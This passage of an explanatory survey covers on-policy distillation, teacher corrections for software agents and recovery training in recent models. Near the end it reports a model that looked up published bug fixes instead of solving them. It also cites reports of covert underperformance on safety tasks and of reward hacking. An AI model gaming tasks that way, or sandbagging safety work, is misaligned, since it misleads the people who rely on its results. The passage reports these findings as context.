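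The drawback is less varied text. Agarwal and colleagues found that the best divergence depends on the task. *MiniLLM*'s training also needed help to stay stable. *Iterative Layer-wise Distillation for Efficient Compression of Large Language Models* (Kovalev and Tikhomirov, 2025) lists three stabilizing measures, one of which mixes the teacher's choices into the text the student generates.

### Cost and accuracy

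*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, starting both from the same 8-billion-parameter model already trained on teachers' answers. The table shows the results on AIME'24, a set of math competition problems.

| Training | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 64 attempts | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
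| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation produced a more accurate model than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the compute. The middle column suggests that reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, while distillation also helped it solve new ones. But the comparison assumes that someone has already trained a stronger teacher.

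*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the saving to the amount of feedback. A reward gives a fixed amount of information per attempt, regardless of its length, whereas a teacher's feedback grows with the number of tokens.

Later in 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* replicated the Qwen3 result, reporting that it matched reinforcement learning on reasoning tests with a fraction of the compute. Sources disagree on the size of the saving. McKay's *Thinking Machines Claims 30x Cost Cut for Training AI Models* gives a factor of 30 in the headline but about ten in the text, which has the same figure of 1,800 GPU-hours as the Qwen3 report. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post, gives a factor of 50 to 100, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* attributes that range to self-distillation. Qwen3's factor of ten is the clearest figure, because the report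 gives the GPU-hours for both distillation and reinforcement learning.

None of these comparisons shows whether it matters that the student wrote the text. Chen, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), using models they had compressed from 16 bits per weight to fewer than three. The teacher was usually the original, uncompressed model. Distillation on fixed text had restored most of the compressed models' accuracy on short questions but much less on long problems. On a set of mathematics problems, 70% of one compressed model's solutions ended in repetitive loops, compared with 12% of the original's.

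After on-policy distillation, that model looped in 17% of solutions. The researchers also trained two models further on either their own text or the teacher's, for the same number of steps. Training on their own text did better in all 16 comparisons. In one, it raised accuracy on the mathematics set from 20.6% to 45.6%, while training on the teacher's text raised it only to 23.2%. However, the models that trained on their own text were also rewarded for correct answers, which probably accounts for part of the difference.

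### When the teacher reads text it would not have written

Covariate shift can also affect the teacher model. The teacher can calculate next-token probabilities after any text the student writes, but those probabilities may be unreliable after a long, confused argument that it would never have written.

*Meet Students Where They Are* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a teacher could finish a weaker student's solutions to competition problems. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, got 61.0% right from scratch, 28.9% when it continued from the halfway point of the student's solutions, and 22.4% when it continued from the 90% point. The student itself got 12.5% right, so the teacher's lead fell from 48.5 points to 9.9. With another pair of models, the lead fell from 17.1 points to 6.9, and on-policy distillation raised the student's accuracy by only 0.6 points.

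Part of this drop may come from errors in the text rather than its unfamiliarity, since a solution that is already half wrong is harder to finish correctly. The researchers did not test how well the teacher continues its own unfinished solutions. *Teacher Should Think Ahead* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that it matters who wrote the text. The teacher's next-token predictions became more certain as the teacher continued a student's partial answer, but not as the student continued it from the same point.

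*Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem "reversed exposure bias". As evidence, it reports that the teacher gives the student's tokens lower probabilities than the student does. This is weak evidence, because the average of Δ_t is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative whenever the two models differ, even if the teacher is completely reliable.

Unreliable scores do more damage because they have no lower limit. *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the signal can be extremely negative when the teacher gives the student's token almost no probability. If the student's probability is 0.5 and the teacher's is one in a million, Δ is −13.1, while the highest possible Δ for the same token is +0.69. A few tokens with very negative signals can dominate an update and make training unstable.

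### Four repairs

These four works each propose a repair. The table shows the average gains in percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation.

| Repair | Gain |
|---|---|
| Train the teacher on the student's text | 3.8, 3.0 and 0.8 in mathematics, for three pairs of models |
| Let the teacher continue for a few tokens | 4.4 and 2.6 in mathematics, and 3.5 and 1.05 in programming, for two pairs |
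| Backtrack when the student strays | About zero |
| Limit unreliable updates | 3.4 to 4.6 on mixed tests, in three setups |

We can't rank the repairs from these figures because the models and tests differ. In addition, the mathematics scores for the second repair count a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is correct.

Zhang and colleagues trained the teacher to continue the student's text. They cut the student's solutions off at random points, had the teacher finish them, and rewarded correct final answers. The teacher then went back to scoring. Its accuracy when continuing from halfway through a student's solution rose from 28.9% to 49.9%, although its accuracy from scratch fell from 61.0% to 54.4%. Giving the teacher the same amount of reinforcement learning on complete problems improved the students by only 0.5 and 2.2 points in the two teacher-student pairs where the researchers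 tried it. Practice on student text therefore helped more than extra training alone, especially in the first pair. The researchers ran each experiment once and caution against relying on the smallest gain, 0.8 points.

Zhou and colleagues pick the positions in a student's answer where the student and teacher disagree most. From each position, the teacher continues the text for a few tokens, and the student learns to imitate that continuation in addition to learning from the teacher's usual scoring of its text. This resembles a human briefly taking over from a robot, and, like DAgger, it provides the teacher's own action.

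Longer continuations make the teacher more certain but move further from what the student would write. In programming, eight tokens worked best among fixed lengths from 2 to 16. Choosing the length separately for each continuation gave an average of 5.7 tokens and scored only 0.35 points higher. For the smaller pair of models, ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's text also beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 2.7 points in mathematics, so the baseline for the repair was weak there.

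In Wang and colleagues' backtracking method, the teacher rates how likely each step of the student's reasoning is as the student writes it. If a rating falls below a threshold, the program looks back for the step where the rating dropped most sharply, and the teacher continues from just before it. The threshold is lower where the teacher is uncertain, since several next steps may be reasonable.

The training text contains the student's mistake, then a word such as "However", then the teacher's correction. This teaches the student to recover from its own errors without requiring the teacher to continue from them. RaC's operators likewise moved the robot back before trying again.

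Backtracking beat the best alternative, in which the teacher replaces unlikely steps as the student writes, by an average of 7.3 points with one teacher and 2.5 with another. Compared with on-policy distillation, it scored about one point higher on two mathematics tests and 0.2 points lower on a third. Its practical advantages are that it needs less memory and works when the teacher and student have different vocabularies.

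**Limiting updates.** Xing and colleagues use the ordinary signal for a token with probability

min(π_T / π_S, 1).

In the apple example this is 0.03/0.60, so the plus sign's score of −3.00 would count only 5% of the time. Otherwise the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for its most likely tokens, which point directly to the minus sign. The student also starts some answers from openings the teacher wrote, which become shorter until they disappear.

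Separate tests suggest that limiting the size of updates accounts for the smaller part of the benefit. In mathematics, capping extreme scores gained 1.1 points and ignoring them gained 0.9, but replacing them with the teacher's own preferences gained 2.2. The full method gained 3.1, with the teacher's openings supplying the rest. Both this method and the short continuations therefore improve on plain scoring by showing the student what the teacher would write.

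### Self-distillation and leaked answers

The teacher can be the same model as the student, but with extra information, such as the correct answer or a close-up of the relevant part of an image. In this method, called *self-distillation*, the student writes without the extra information and learns from the teacher's scores. This requires no stronger model, and the teacher and student always share a vocabulary. Self-distillation can also transfer a habit. In LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026), a model learned to reason more briefly without any reward for the task itself, and it performed about as well as before.

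The student may learn to give the answer without learning how to find it. If the teacher is given the answer 42, it will assign 42 a high probability even where the student's reasoning doesn't support it, and training then rewards the student for guessing. DAgger has the same problem when the expert has information the learner lacks, such as which door hides a prize.

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CV-OPD*, looked for this in a model that answers questions about images. During training, the teacher received a close-up of the region containing the answer. The researchers covered that region in the test images. When they covered it in black, the distilled model got 43.5% of the questions right and the original model 42.4%. When they covered it with random noise, the scores were 48.7% and 42.9%. Since neither model could see the evidence, the distilled model's lead suggests that it had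 learned to guess better. But the lead is small with the black covering, and the distilled model scored 7.3 points higher than the original on uncovered images, so much of what it learned may be real visual skill.

Their remedy adds a second teacher that receives an irrelevant part of the image. Training moves the student toward the informed teacher and away from the second, which discourages answers that don't depend on the evidence. It also skips questions that the student failed in all eight attempts. Average accuracy on six tests rose from 75.9% to 78.2%, and training took about 10% longer.

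Giving the teacher extra information may also harm the student's ability to recover from mistakes. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Kaur and colleagues in which informed teachers made reasoning models worse by disturbing the training signal at the points where the models choose between approaches or correct themselves, plausibly because a teacher that knows the answer has little need to stop and check. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by using the correct answer only to calculate the teacher's reward, so the teacher never sees it.

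### The case for training only on the teacher's text

Sampling text from the student may not be worth the extra compute if better use of the teacher's own text can also reduce exposure bias. In *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026) measure exposure bias as the difference between the student's average distance from the teacher's probabilities on student-written text and on teacher-written text.

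They compare *soft labels*, the teacher's full set of probabilities for the next token, with *hard labels*, the single token the teacher wrote. Soft labels contain more information, but a mixture of the two produced better students. With the mixture, the student matched the teacher less closely on the teacher's text, but the reduction in exposure bias more than compensated.

Their explanation divides a text into "bridges", where only one token is right, and "gardens", where several are fine. The choice between plus and minus is a bridge, while the choice between "great" and "excellent" is usually a garden. In theory, they tell the two apart by forcing one token at one position, letting the teacher write everything else, and calculating how much the student's mismatch with the teacher increases. This is close to the definition of recoverability, with the mismatch as the cost. Hard labels help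 on bridges because they concentrate the student's probability on one token, while soft labels preserve the variety that gardens allow.

In a comparison with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student, a fixed mixture scored 1.43% higher than on-policy distillation and used 9.7 times less compute per training step, but the comparison covered only this pair of models. The benefit of student sampling may also depend on the length of the answers. In Chen and colleagues' compressed Qwen3 models, distillation on fixed text preserved 86% of the original performance on short questions, but only 27% on the mathematics set and 16% on a harder one with much longer solutions.

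Mixed labels can also be combined with student sampling, since mixing changes the labels while student sampling changes the text being labeled. On student-written text, mixed labels did better than soft labels alone in both reasoning and programming. A developer who lacks the resources for student sampling can therefore start with mixed labels on the teacher's text, and add the student's own text later if long answers still go wrong.

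## Expert corrections for software agents that work over many turns

A software agent's mistakes can change both the files it works on and the text it reads next. In on-policy distillation, the teacher scores the student's actions but never acts, so the student doesn't see where a better action would have led. Several groups have therefore gone back to letting the teacher take over partway through a run.

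### Fixing a bug over dozens of turns

The usual test is SWE-bench, a collection of real problem reports from GitHub. The agent receives a codebase and a report, finds the relevant code, edits it and submits a patch. It succeeds only if the patch passes tests it can't see. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which people have checked for clear descriptions and fair tests. A run can take up to 80 turns.

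Lauffer and colleagues print the full transcript of the run in which a student searched for 29 turns without finding the bug. The bug was in yamllint, a program that checks configuration files. It accepted the files to ignore as a single string but not as a list. The student kept reopening the same files, fifty lines at a time. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over, it read the end of one file, found two places where the code expected a string, and wrote a short script that reproduced the error. Its first fix was incomplete, so it kept editing and testing until the program's whole test suite passed. The student had already displayed every line of the file with the bug, so it had the information it needed but didn't use it to find the bug.

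### A student that starts and a teacher that finishes

Lauffer and colleagues call such runs *on-policy expert corrections*. They produce them as follows.

1. Pick a switch turn at random between 0 and 30.
2. Let the student work until that turn. If it submits a patch earlier, discard the run.
3. Rewrite the history in the teacher's usual format and let the teacher finish. Nothing tells the teacher that another model wrote the earlier turns.
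4. Keep the run only if the patch passes the tests.
5. Discard runs that repeat an identical action three times in a row or read files 20 or more times in a row.
6. Train the student on the teacher's turns only. The student's turns stay in the input, but training "masks" them, which means they don't count toward the loss.

In DAgger, the teacher would give one action for each state the student reached. Here the teacher continues to the end of the task, so the tests can show whether its corrections worked. But only the teacher's first turn starts from a history that the student produced alone. After that, the history contains more and more of the teacher's work, and DAgger's no-regret guarantee doesn't apply.

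The main experiment used a 32-billion-parameter student that had already trained on 2,000 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also the teacher. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks each version solved.

| Further training | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 3,000 teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 teacher runs and 961 corrections | 39.0% |
| 2,000 teacher runs and 961 corrections | 40.0% |
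| Corrections without masking | 31.8% |
| Corrections without the repetition filter | 36.4% |

The second and fourth rows use nearly the same number of runs, so replacing about a third of the teacher's runs with corrections raised the score by four points, or 20 tasks. With about 2,000 runs, replacing half of them added 23 tasks. These gains are modest, since a score of 40% on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Changes in the test setup can shift scores by about as much. An earlier model trained on about 5,000 of Claude's runs had a published score of 40.2%, but Lauffer and colleagues measured 36.4% in their own test.

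Masking has a larger effect. Without it, the student lost nearly all its gains. Training on runs that the student completed alone also severely reduced its performance, even though these runs had passed the tests and the repetition filter. A likely reason is that imitating a successful run makes every action in it more probable, including the useless ones. GPT-5's classification of the failures fits this explanation. Failure to follow instructions accounted for 40.8% of the original student's unsuccessful patches, 24.2% after training with masking, and 47.0% after training without it. A smaller 7-billion-parameter student gained little or nothing from its own runs, with or without masking.

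The repetition filter removed only 3.6% of the 32B runs but improved performance by 3.6 points. Agents sometimes solve an easy task despite getting stuck in a loop, so a run that passes the tests isn't always a good training example. The filter may have been looser than described, because the yamllint transcript from the training data has 27 file views in a row before the teacher takes over.

There is little sign that the corrections taught the student to escape from loops. Among failed runs that ended without a patch, the share stuck in a loop was 58.0% before training, 50.0% after training on teacher runs alone, and 53.7% with corrections. Lauffer and colleagues also compared early and late switches, using 372 corrections and 372 teacher runs each time. Switches at turns 0–6 led to a score of 31.0%, and those at turns 16–30 led to 32.6%. The difference is eight tasks, too few to show that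 late switches are better.

### Mixing student and teacher turn by turn

Li and colleagues stay closer to DAgger. At each turn, the program randomly picks whether the student or the teacher acts, but the teacher always supplies the label. The teacher acts on every turn in the first round, 80% of turns in the second, and 60% in each of the last three. Each round covers 512 tasks. The student then trains on the teacher's labels from that round's runs, excluding runs that ended without a valid patch.

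The student therefore rarely works alone for long. When it has a 40% chance of acting at each turn, the chance that it takes all of the next ten turns is about 0.01%. The training data can include responses to a few bad steps, but hardly ever to a long failed search like the one in yamllint. A second version of the method covers such searches, because the student acts alone for up to 40 turns before the teacher finishes. Li and colleagues name this version after AggreVaTe, but it trains the student on the teacher's actions, not on the cost-to-go.

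The students had 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B. The 100 held-out tasks came from SWE-Gym, which also supplied the training tasks.

| Training | 4B, held-out | 4B, Verified | 8B, held-out | 8B, Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 11.2% | 2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8% | 11.6% | 4% | 8.2% |
| Fine-tuning on teacher runs | 15% | 22.9% | 12% | 23.4% |
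| On-policy distillation | 16% | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 16% | 24.5% | 17% | 27.3% |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | 17% | 27.3% | 19% | 29.8% |

Mixing did best in every column, but ordinary fine-tuning alone produced most of the improvement. On Verified, the 4B student gained 16.1 points with mixing and 11.7 with ordinary fine-tuning. Part of the gain came from submitting a patch more often, which the student did in 52% of its runs before training and about 98% after either method.

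### Measuring the drift

Both groups also measured how far the student departs from the teacher, in different ways. Lauffer and colleagues compared histories. They took ten tasks, ran each model 50 times, and used a separate model to convert the history at every turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers. For each turn they calculated the Fréchet distance between groups of ten student runs and ten teacher runs:

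d² = |μ_S − μ_T|² + tr(Σ_S + Σ_T − 2(Σ_SΣ_T)^{1/2}),

where μ is the average vector of a group and Σ its covariance, which describes how the vectors spread out. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. Groups of the teacher's own runs stayed close to each other throughout, so chance differences between runs don't explain the gap. Both students had already trained on the teacher's runs, which means that cloning had not prevented the drift. The exact distances deserve less trust than the trend, because ten vectors can reveal spread in at most nine of the 4,096 dimensions.

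Li and colleagues ran the 4B student once on each of 100 tasks and calculated the reverse KL divergence between the student's and teacher's actions at the states the student reached. With fine-tuning on teacher runs, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With mixing, it fell to about 0.10 and stayed there. The rise would be expected from covariate shift, since further training on the teacher's states made the student less like the teacher on its own states.

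The teacher and student can agree more about what to do next even as their histories drift apart. On ALFWorld, a simulated household that the agent controls through text, *ATOD* (2026) found a larger gap between the two models' probabilities in early turns than in late ones, and it warns that a small late gap doesn't necessarily indicate successful learning. *State-OPD* (2026) removed the student's earlier reasoning from the history, after which the gap no longer shrank in later turns and the teacher finished more tasks from the same positions. The student's text had apparently shifted the teacher's predictions toward the student's, much as wrong drafts influence reasoning models. A small late gap can therefore mean either that the student has learned from the teacher or that the student's text has misled the teacher.

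### Whose states, whose actions and what weight

Li and colleagues describe all these methods with one formula. Each one adjusts the student π to maximize the average of

w(s, a) log π(a | s),

where s is a state, a is an action taken or recommended there, and w is a weight. The methods differ in where s and a come from and in how they set w. The last row of the table puts on-policy expert corrections in the same terms.

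| Method | States | Actions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teacher runs | Teacher's | Teacher's | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | Student's | Student's | How much better the run did than other attempts |
| On-policy distillation | Student's | Student's | log(π_T / π_S) |
| Turn-by-turn mixing | Mixed within each run | Teacher's | 1 |
| On-policy expert corrections | Student's until the switch, then increasingly the teacher's | Teacher's, after the switch | 1 if the run passes the tests and filter, otherwise 0 |

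*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) describes a similar scheme. It shows that training a student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities on text the student wrote is the same as DAgger's supervised step, with probabilities in place of a single label.

Expert actions matter most when the student almost never tries the right action, since reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation can only reinforce actions the student samples. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examined turns in ALFWorld where a student had made a damaging mistake. On-policy distillation taught the student to avoid the mistake but not what to do instead. The median probability of the mistake fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001, but the probability of the correct action was still below 0.01 at every one of these turns.

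### How strong the software evidence is

Each held-out task counts for one percentage point in Li and colleagues' results, so the 4B scores of 15%, 16% and 17% are one task apart and can't rank the methods. The Verified scores are more informative because they cover 466 tasks (another 34 would not run on the researchers' system). On these, mixing beat on-policy distillation by about 18 tasks at 4B and 17 at 8B. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so neither lead is conclusive alone, but the methods finished in the same order at both sizes.

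Mixing could also draw on more data, up to 2,560 runs, while fine-tuning used the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests. But mixing still did better when both methods had equal numbers of training samples, which makes the extra data a less likely explanation for its advantage. In that comparison, on 100 of the Verified tasks, mixing reached 26%, while fine-tuning peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%.

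The comparison with reinforcement learning is the weakest. That baseline trained on 293 tasks, while the other methods trained on up to 2,338. It also had little training signal, because it learns by comparing several attempts at the same task and gets no signal if they all fail or all succeed. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with a 30-billion-parameter student that repairs artificially inserted bugs. Of 63 groups of four attempts, 47 had only failures and three had only successes, so 79% of the groups provided no signal. A teacher solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once. Liang and colleagues therefore fine-tune the student on the teacher's solutions to tasks it always fails, then use reinforcement learning on tasks where it sometimes succeeds.

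Reinforcement learning can do much better when the student succeeds often enough. WebShop is a simulated online store where an agent has to find and buy a suitable product. According to He and colleagues, a model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded in 4.6% of attempts before training, 10.1% after on-policy self-distillation and 57.0% after reinforcement learning.

Li and colleagues also classify the remaining failures, but some of their percentages are based on very few runs. After mixing, only 2.1% of the 4B student's runs, or about ten, ended without a patch. They report that 57.5% of these ran out of room for text, but a simple share of ten runs would be a multiple of 10%. This figure is weak support for their conclusion that long histories are now the main obstacle.

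All these students are small by current standards. The leading agents of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Stronger models exist even among those with downloadable weights. The model that Li and colleagues used as the teacher in May was the student for Liang and colleagues in November. It solved 27.7% of SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark with longer tasks, before Liang and colleagues trained it, and 31.7% afterwards. Their default teacher, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, solved 38.5%. None of the experiments tests a frontier model as the student, and there may be no stronger model to take over from one.

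### How long the teacher should stay in control

Lauffer and colleagues let the teacher finish every run, and Li and colleagues ask it for one action at a time. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tested lengths in between and counted the cost of every teacher call, including calls whose output the researchers discarded. In one test, on 70 command-line tasks, an 8-billion-parameter student trained with added three-turn teacher continuations from the student's states scored 5.4 points higher than the best student trained only on full demonstrations (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.4), at 83% lower teacher cost. Three-turn continuations also scored 7.8 points higher than one-turn continuations (0.6 to 15.0) and cost 11% more. Letting the teacher finish the run brought no clear further gain.

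A single action by the teacher may be too short to show how to recover, while late turns come from states produced more by the teacher's actions than by the student's. In a test with questions that require several searches, removing the last turns of the teacher's long continuations slightly improved the student. The researchers suspect that these continuations are often long because the teacher itself was struggling.

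In the same work, keeping only successful continuations made no clear difference to accuracy, either on the search questions or in ALFWorld, so discarding failed ones may be unnecessary. The command-line training tasks had no automatic tests, so it is unclear whether this also applies to software. Asking the teacher for help only after the student had failed was more useful, because it cut the teacher's cost by 30% to 42%.

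On ALFWorld, three-turn continuations also did better than on-policy distillation. The student succeeded on 77.2% of tasks in unfamiliar homes, compared with at most 72.9% after distillation, which used about 15 times as much computing time.

Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that any fixed set of corrections goes out of date as the student improves. *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects new corrections throughout training. The current student plays five or ten turns, the teacher plays up to five more, and the student trains on the teacher's turns. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, this raised a weak student's success rate from 0.1% to 7.5%, about half the teacher's 15.6%. On-policy distillation left its success rate at zero, probably because the student's early mistakes ruined the rest of each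 run. With GPT-5.4-mini as the teacher, a student fine-tuned on a fixed set of teacher runs did better for the first two passes through the tasks but then stopped improving. After five passes, the student that received new corrections was 13 points ahead.

The teacher's share of control can also adjust automatically. In *DTDD* (2026), the teacher takes over whenever its disagreement with the student passes a threshold. On ALFWorld, the teacher controlled 90% of the run at first and almost none later, but it stepped in again when training briefly became unstable. The student's best success rate was 81.3%, compared with 76.5% for on-policy distillation.

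### Recovery from mistakes that don't have to be fatal

Corrections at the student's own states are most useful if its mistakes are recoverable. In ALFWorld, researchers can test whether they are, because a program can calculate the shortest way to finish the task from any state. He et al. call an action a *pivotal mistake* if it makes the shortest way longer or the task impossible. They found at least one pivotal mistake in 59% of failed runs by three models. The first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30, and the agents then spent another 18 to 21 turns without recovering.

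In replays of 72 failed runs by an 8-billion-parameter model, the model succeeded 8% of the time without help. Replacing the first pivotal mistake with the correct action raised this to 59%. Leaving the mistake in place but forcing the correct action at the next two turns raised it to 58%, so a little help after the mistake was almost as effective as preventing it. In the older theory's terms, u was small for most of these mistakes, yet the model rarely recovered on its own.

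On-policy distillation lowered the overall failure rate from 79% to 56% of tasks, but failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%. The teacher in this test was a copy of the student with extra information, so a stronger model might have done better. He and colleagues add training in which a teacher reads the finished run, picks out likely mistakes, and gives the correct action at those turns and the next few. On SWE-bench Verified, with a student from another model family (Nemotron-3.5), their method gained 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for on-policy distillation.

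There is less evidence from real web browsing. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* cites 2024 work by Caccia and colleagues, who found that web agents that were better at predicting an expert's actions did not necessarily complete more tasks. They suggested DAgger as a possible remedy.

### Hardware tests

*LLM4Cov* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to chip design. Before a chip goes into production, engineers simulate it with a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the design and measures coverage, which is how much of the design those inputs exercise. The agent writes a testbench, receives the simulator's report, and rewrites the testbench up to three times. It passes if the coverage exceeds a threshold that experts set.

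For training, the student writes several drafts, and the program picks mainly those with the lowest coverage. A model then proposes revisions, and the student learns from the one that improves coverage most. A student with 4 billion parameters passed 28.4% of 83 designs before training and 60.2% after learning from the teacher's own drafts and revisions. Training on the teacher's revisions of the student's drafts raised this to 67.0%, and training on the student's revisions of its own drafts raised it to 69.2%. The teacher passed only 63.9%. The student could overtake the teacher because the revisions it learned from were chosen by simulator results rather than by the teacher's judgment.

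Learning from its own work helped this student but hurt the 32B software agent. One difference is that Zhang and colleagues trained on single revisions that had measurably improved the result, while the software agent imitated every action in its successful runs.

They also kept old mistakes out of the input by giving the model only the design, the latest testbench and the latest report at each step. The teacher passed 63.9% of designs this way and 59.5% with the full history. The latest file contains nearly everything the agent needs for this task. An agent searching a large codebase needs a record of where it has already looked, so it can't discard its history as easily.

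## What recovery training the leading agents get

Developers of much larger models also train them on their own runs, mainly through *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts a task, an automatic check such as a set of tests determines whether it succeeded, and training makes the actions in successful runs more likely. Several developers add on-policy distillation. Developers rarely describe either method as recovery training, so readers mostly have to infer how much practice the agents get in recovering from mistakes.

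### What open-weight developers report

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of training two models, Pro with about a trillion parameters and Flash with 310 billion. Reinforcement learning follows a short round of supervised fine-tuning, and each step collects 16 attempts at each of 1,568 tasks, or about 25,000 runs. A run averages 110,000 to 150,000 tokens. The 30 steps that Xiaomi charts total about 750,000 runs, whereas Lauffer and colleagues added 961 expert corrections in their main experiment. Coding makes up 68% of the tasks, and the rest are mostly design and general tool use.

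Reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash. It raised Pro's score on DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, from 58.4 to 72.6, and Flash's from 48.7 to 65.7. But the previous Pro model had scored only 19.0, so most of Pro's improvement came before reinforcement learning. Many things changed between the two versions, including a training stage in which the new model learned from transcripts of realistic agent runs, so imitation may still account for much of what these agents can do.

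Xiaomi also describes one kind of explicit recovery training. In early experiments, the model sometimes looked up the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. When asked to repair the testing tool pytest, for example, it installed a newer release and read the corrected code. Xiaomi turned such cases into training examples in which the model reflects on its faulty reasoning, revises that turn and continues properly. The original error stays recognizable in the text, much as in the backtracking method for distillation. Xiaomi found that the examples improved the model's behavior, but they teach recovery from cheating, and a coding agent also has to recover from honest mistakes.

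Other open-weight developers follow a similar plan with less detail:

- DeepSeek trained separate specialist versions of its V4 models with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then merged them through on-policy distillation. In September 2026, DeepSeek credited the results of its newer V4.1-Flash to new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning.
- Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, with runs of up to a million tokens. A set of outside research notes, also titled *Kimi K3*, lists nine specialists that Moonshot combined through on-policy distillation.
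- Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the stages that follow general pretraining, because both versions use the same base model. SiliconANGLE reports that the model practiced complex coding in simulated developer workstations, and that some exercises took days. A separate agent first checked that each exercise had a solution.
- Qwen describes reinforcement learning for Qwen3.5 across "million-agent environments". For Qwen3.7, Alibaba Cloud reports more and better training environments and finds that agent skills generalize from varied ones. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes coding tasks that come with a working environment, so the model can learn directly from what happens when its code runs.

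All of these models therefore train on states they reached themselves. Those states must include the results of their own mistakes, since no model succeeds at every attempt. It is also safe to infer that some successful runs contain a mistake and its repair, and that training reinforces the repair. How often this happens is unknown. Xiaomi tracks scores and token counts throughout training, but these don't distinguish smooth runs from runs that recovered from a mistake.

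### What the distillation is for

Most of these developers use on-policy distillation to combine or preserve skills. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a pipeline in which each new stage of reinforcement learning could damage abilities from earlier ones, so in the final stage, saved copies of the model from those earlier stages act as teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this kind of teacher as a memory of a previous training stage. Z.ai writes that the distillation quickly "recovers" skills, meaning skills the model lost during training. This is different from teaching an agent to recover from a mistake during a task, such as editing the wrong file.

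This kind of distillation can still improve recovery, because the student writes the text that the teacher scores. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes merging twelve specialists into one model, cites the 2011 DAgger paper and explains that the teacher's signal applies to the states the student visits. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes distillation from a larger model, Muse Spark, as teaching the student to recover when its text drifts. It reports that adding this stage between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning consistently improved results. Recovery is the developers' explanation for the improvement rather than a finding.

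| Developer | Reinforcement learning in agent tasks | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | For each V4 specialist; larger scale for V4.1-Flash | Merges the V4 specialists |
| Moonshot | Runs of up to a million tokens for Kimi K3 | Merges nine specialists, according to outside notes |
| Z.ai | Exercises of up to several days for GLM-5.3 | Restores earlier skills in GLM-5 |
| Alibaba | Large and varied sets of environments for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7 | Trains smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones |
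| Xiaomi | About 25,000 runs per step for MiMo-V2.6 | Adds skills that are hard to check automatically |

### What the closed developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish less about their training methods, and some of the clearest confirmation that they use reinforcement learning comes from their reports of problems with it. In *Covert Underperformance on Safety Research Tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI traced a fault in its GPT-6 Astra model partly to reinforcement learning. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon Responsibly and Safely* (October 2026) describes a training run with a misplaced penalty for taking shortcuts. Researchers at Anthropic used some of the company's coding environments for *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025).

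These accounts suggest that the closed models are also trained on their own runs. They give no basis for estimating the number or length of those runs, or for telling whether experts add corrections to them.

### Learning to recover from a pass or a fail

Reinforcement learning and DAgger both train on the learner's own states, but DAgger's expert gives the right action at every state, while a verifiable reward gives one result for the whole run. With such a reward, the learner finds out how to recover from a mistake only if some of its attempts recover.

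Suppose an agent makes eight attempts to fix the same bug. Training in groups of this size is common in research; *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, describes eight attempts per task in five simulated environments. Two go straight to the right file and pass the tests. The other six first edit the wrong file. One of these notices that a test still fails, undoes the edit and eventually passes. The other five keep working on the wrong file and fail.

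A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In a simple version, each attempt gets a reward R of 1 for passing or 0 for failing, and the weight, or *advantage*, of every action in attempt i is

A_i = R_i − (average reward of the group).

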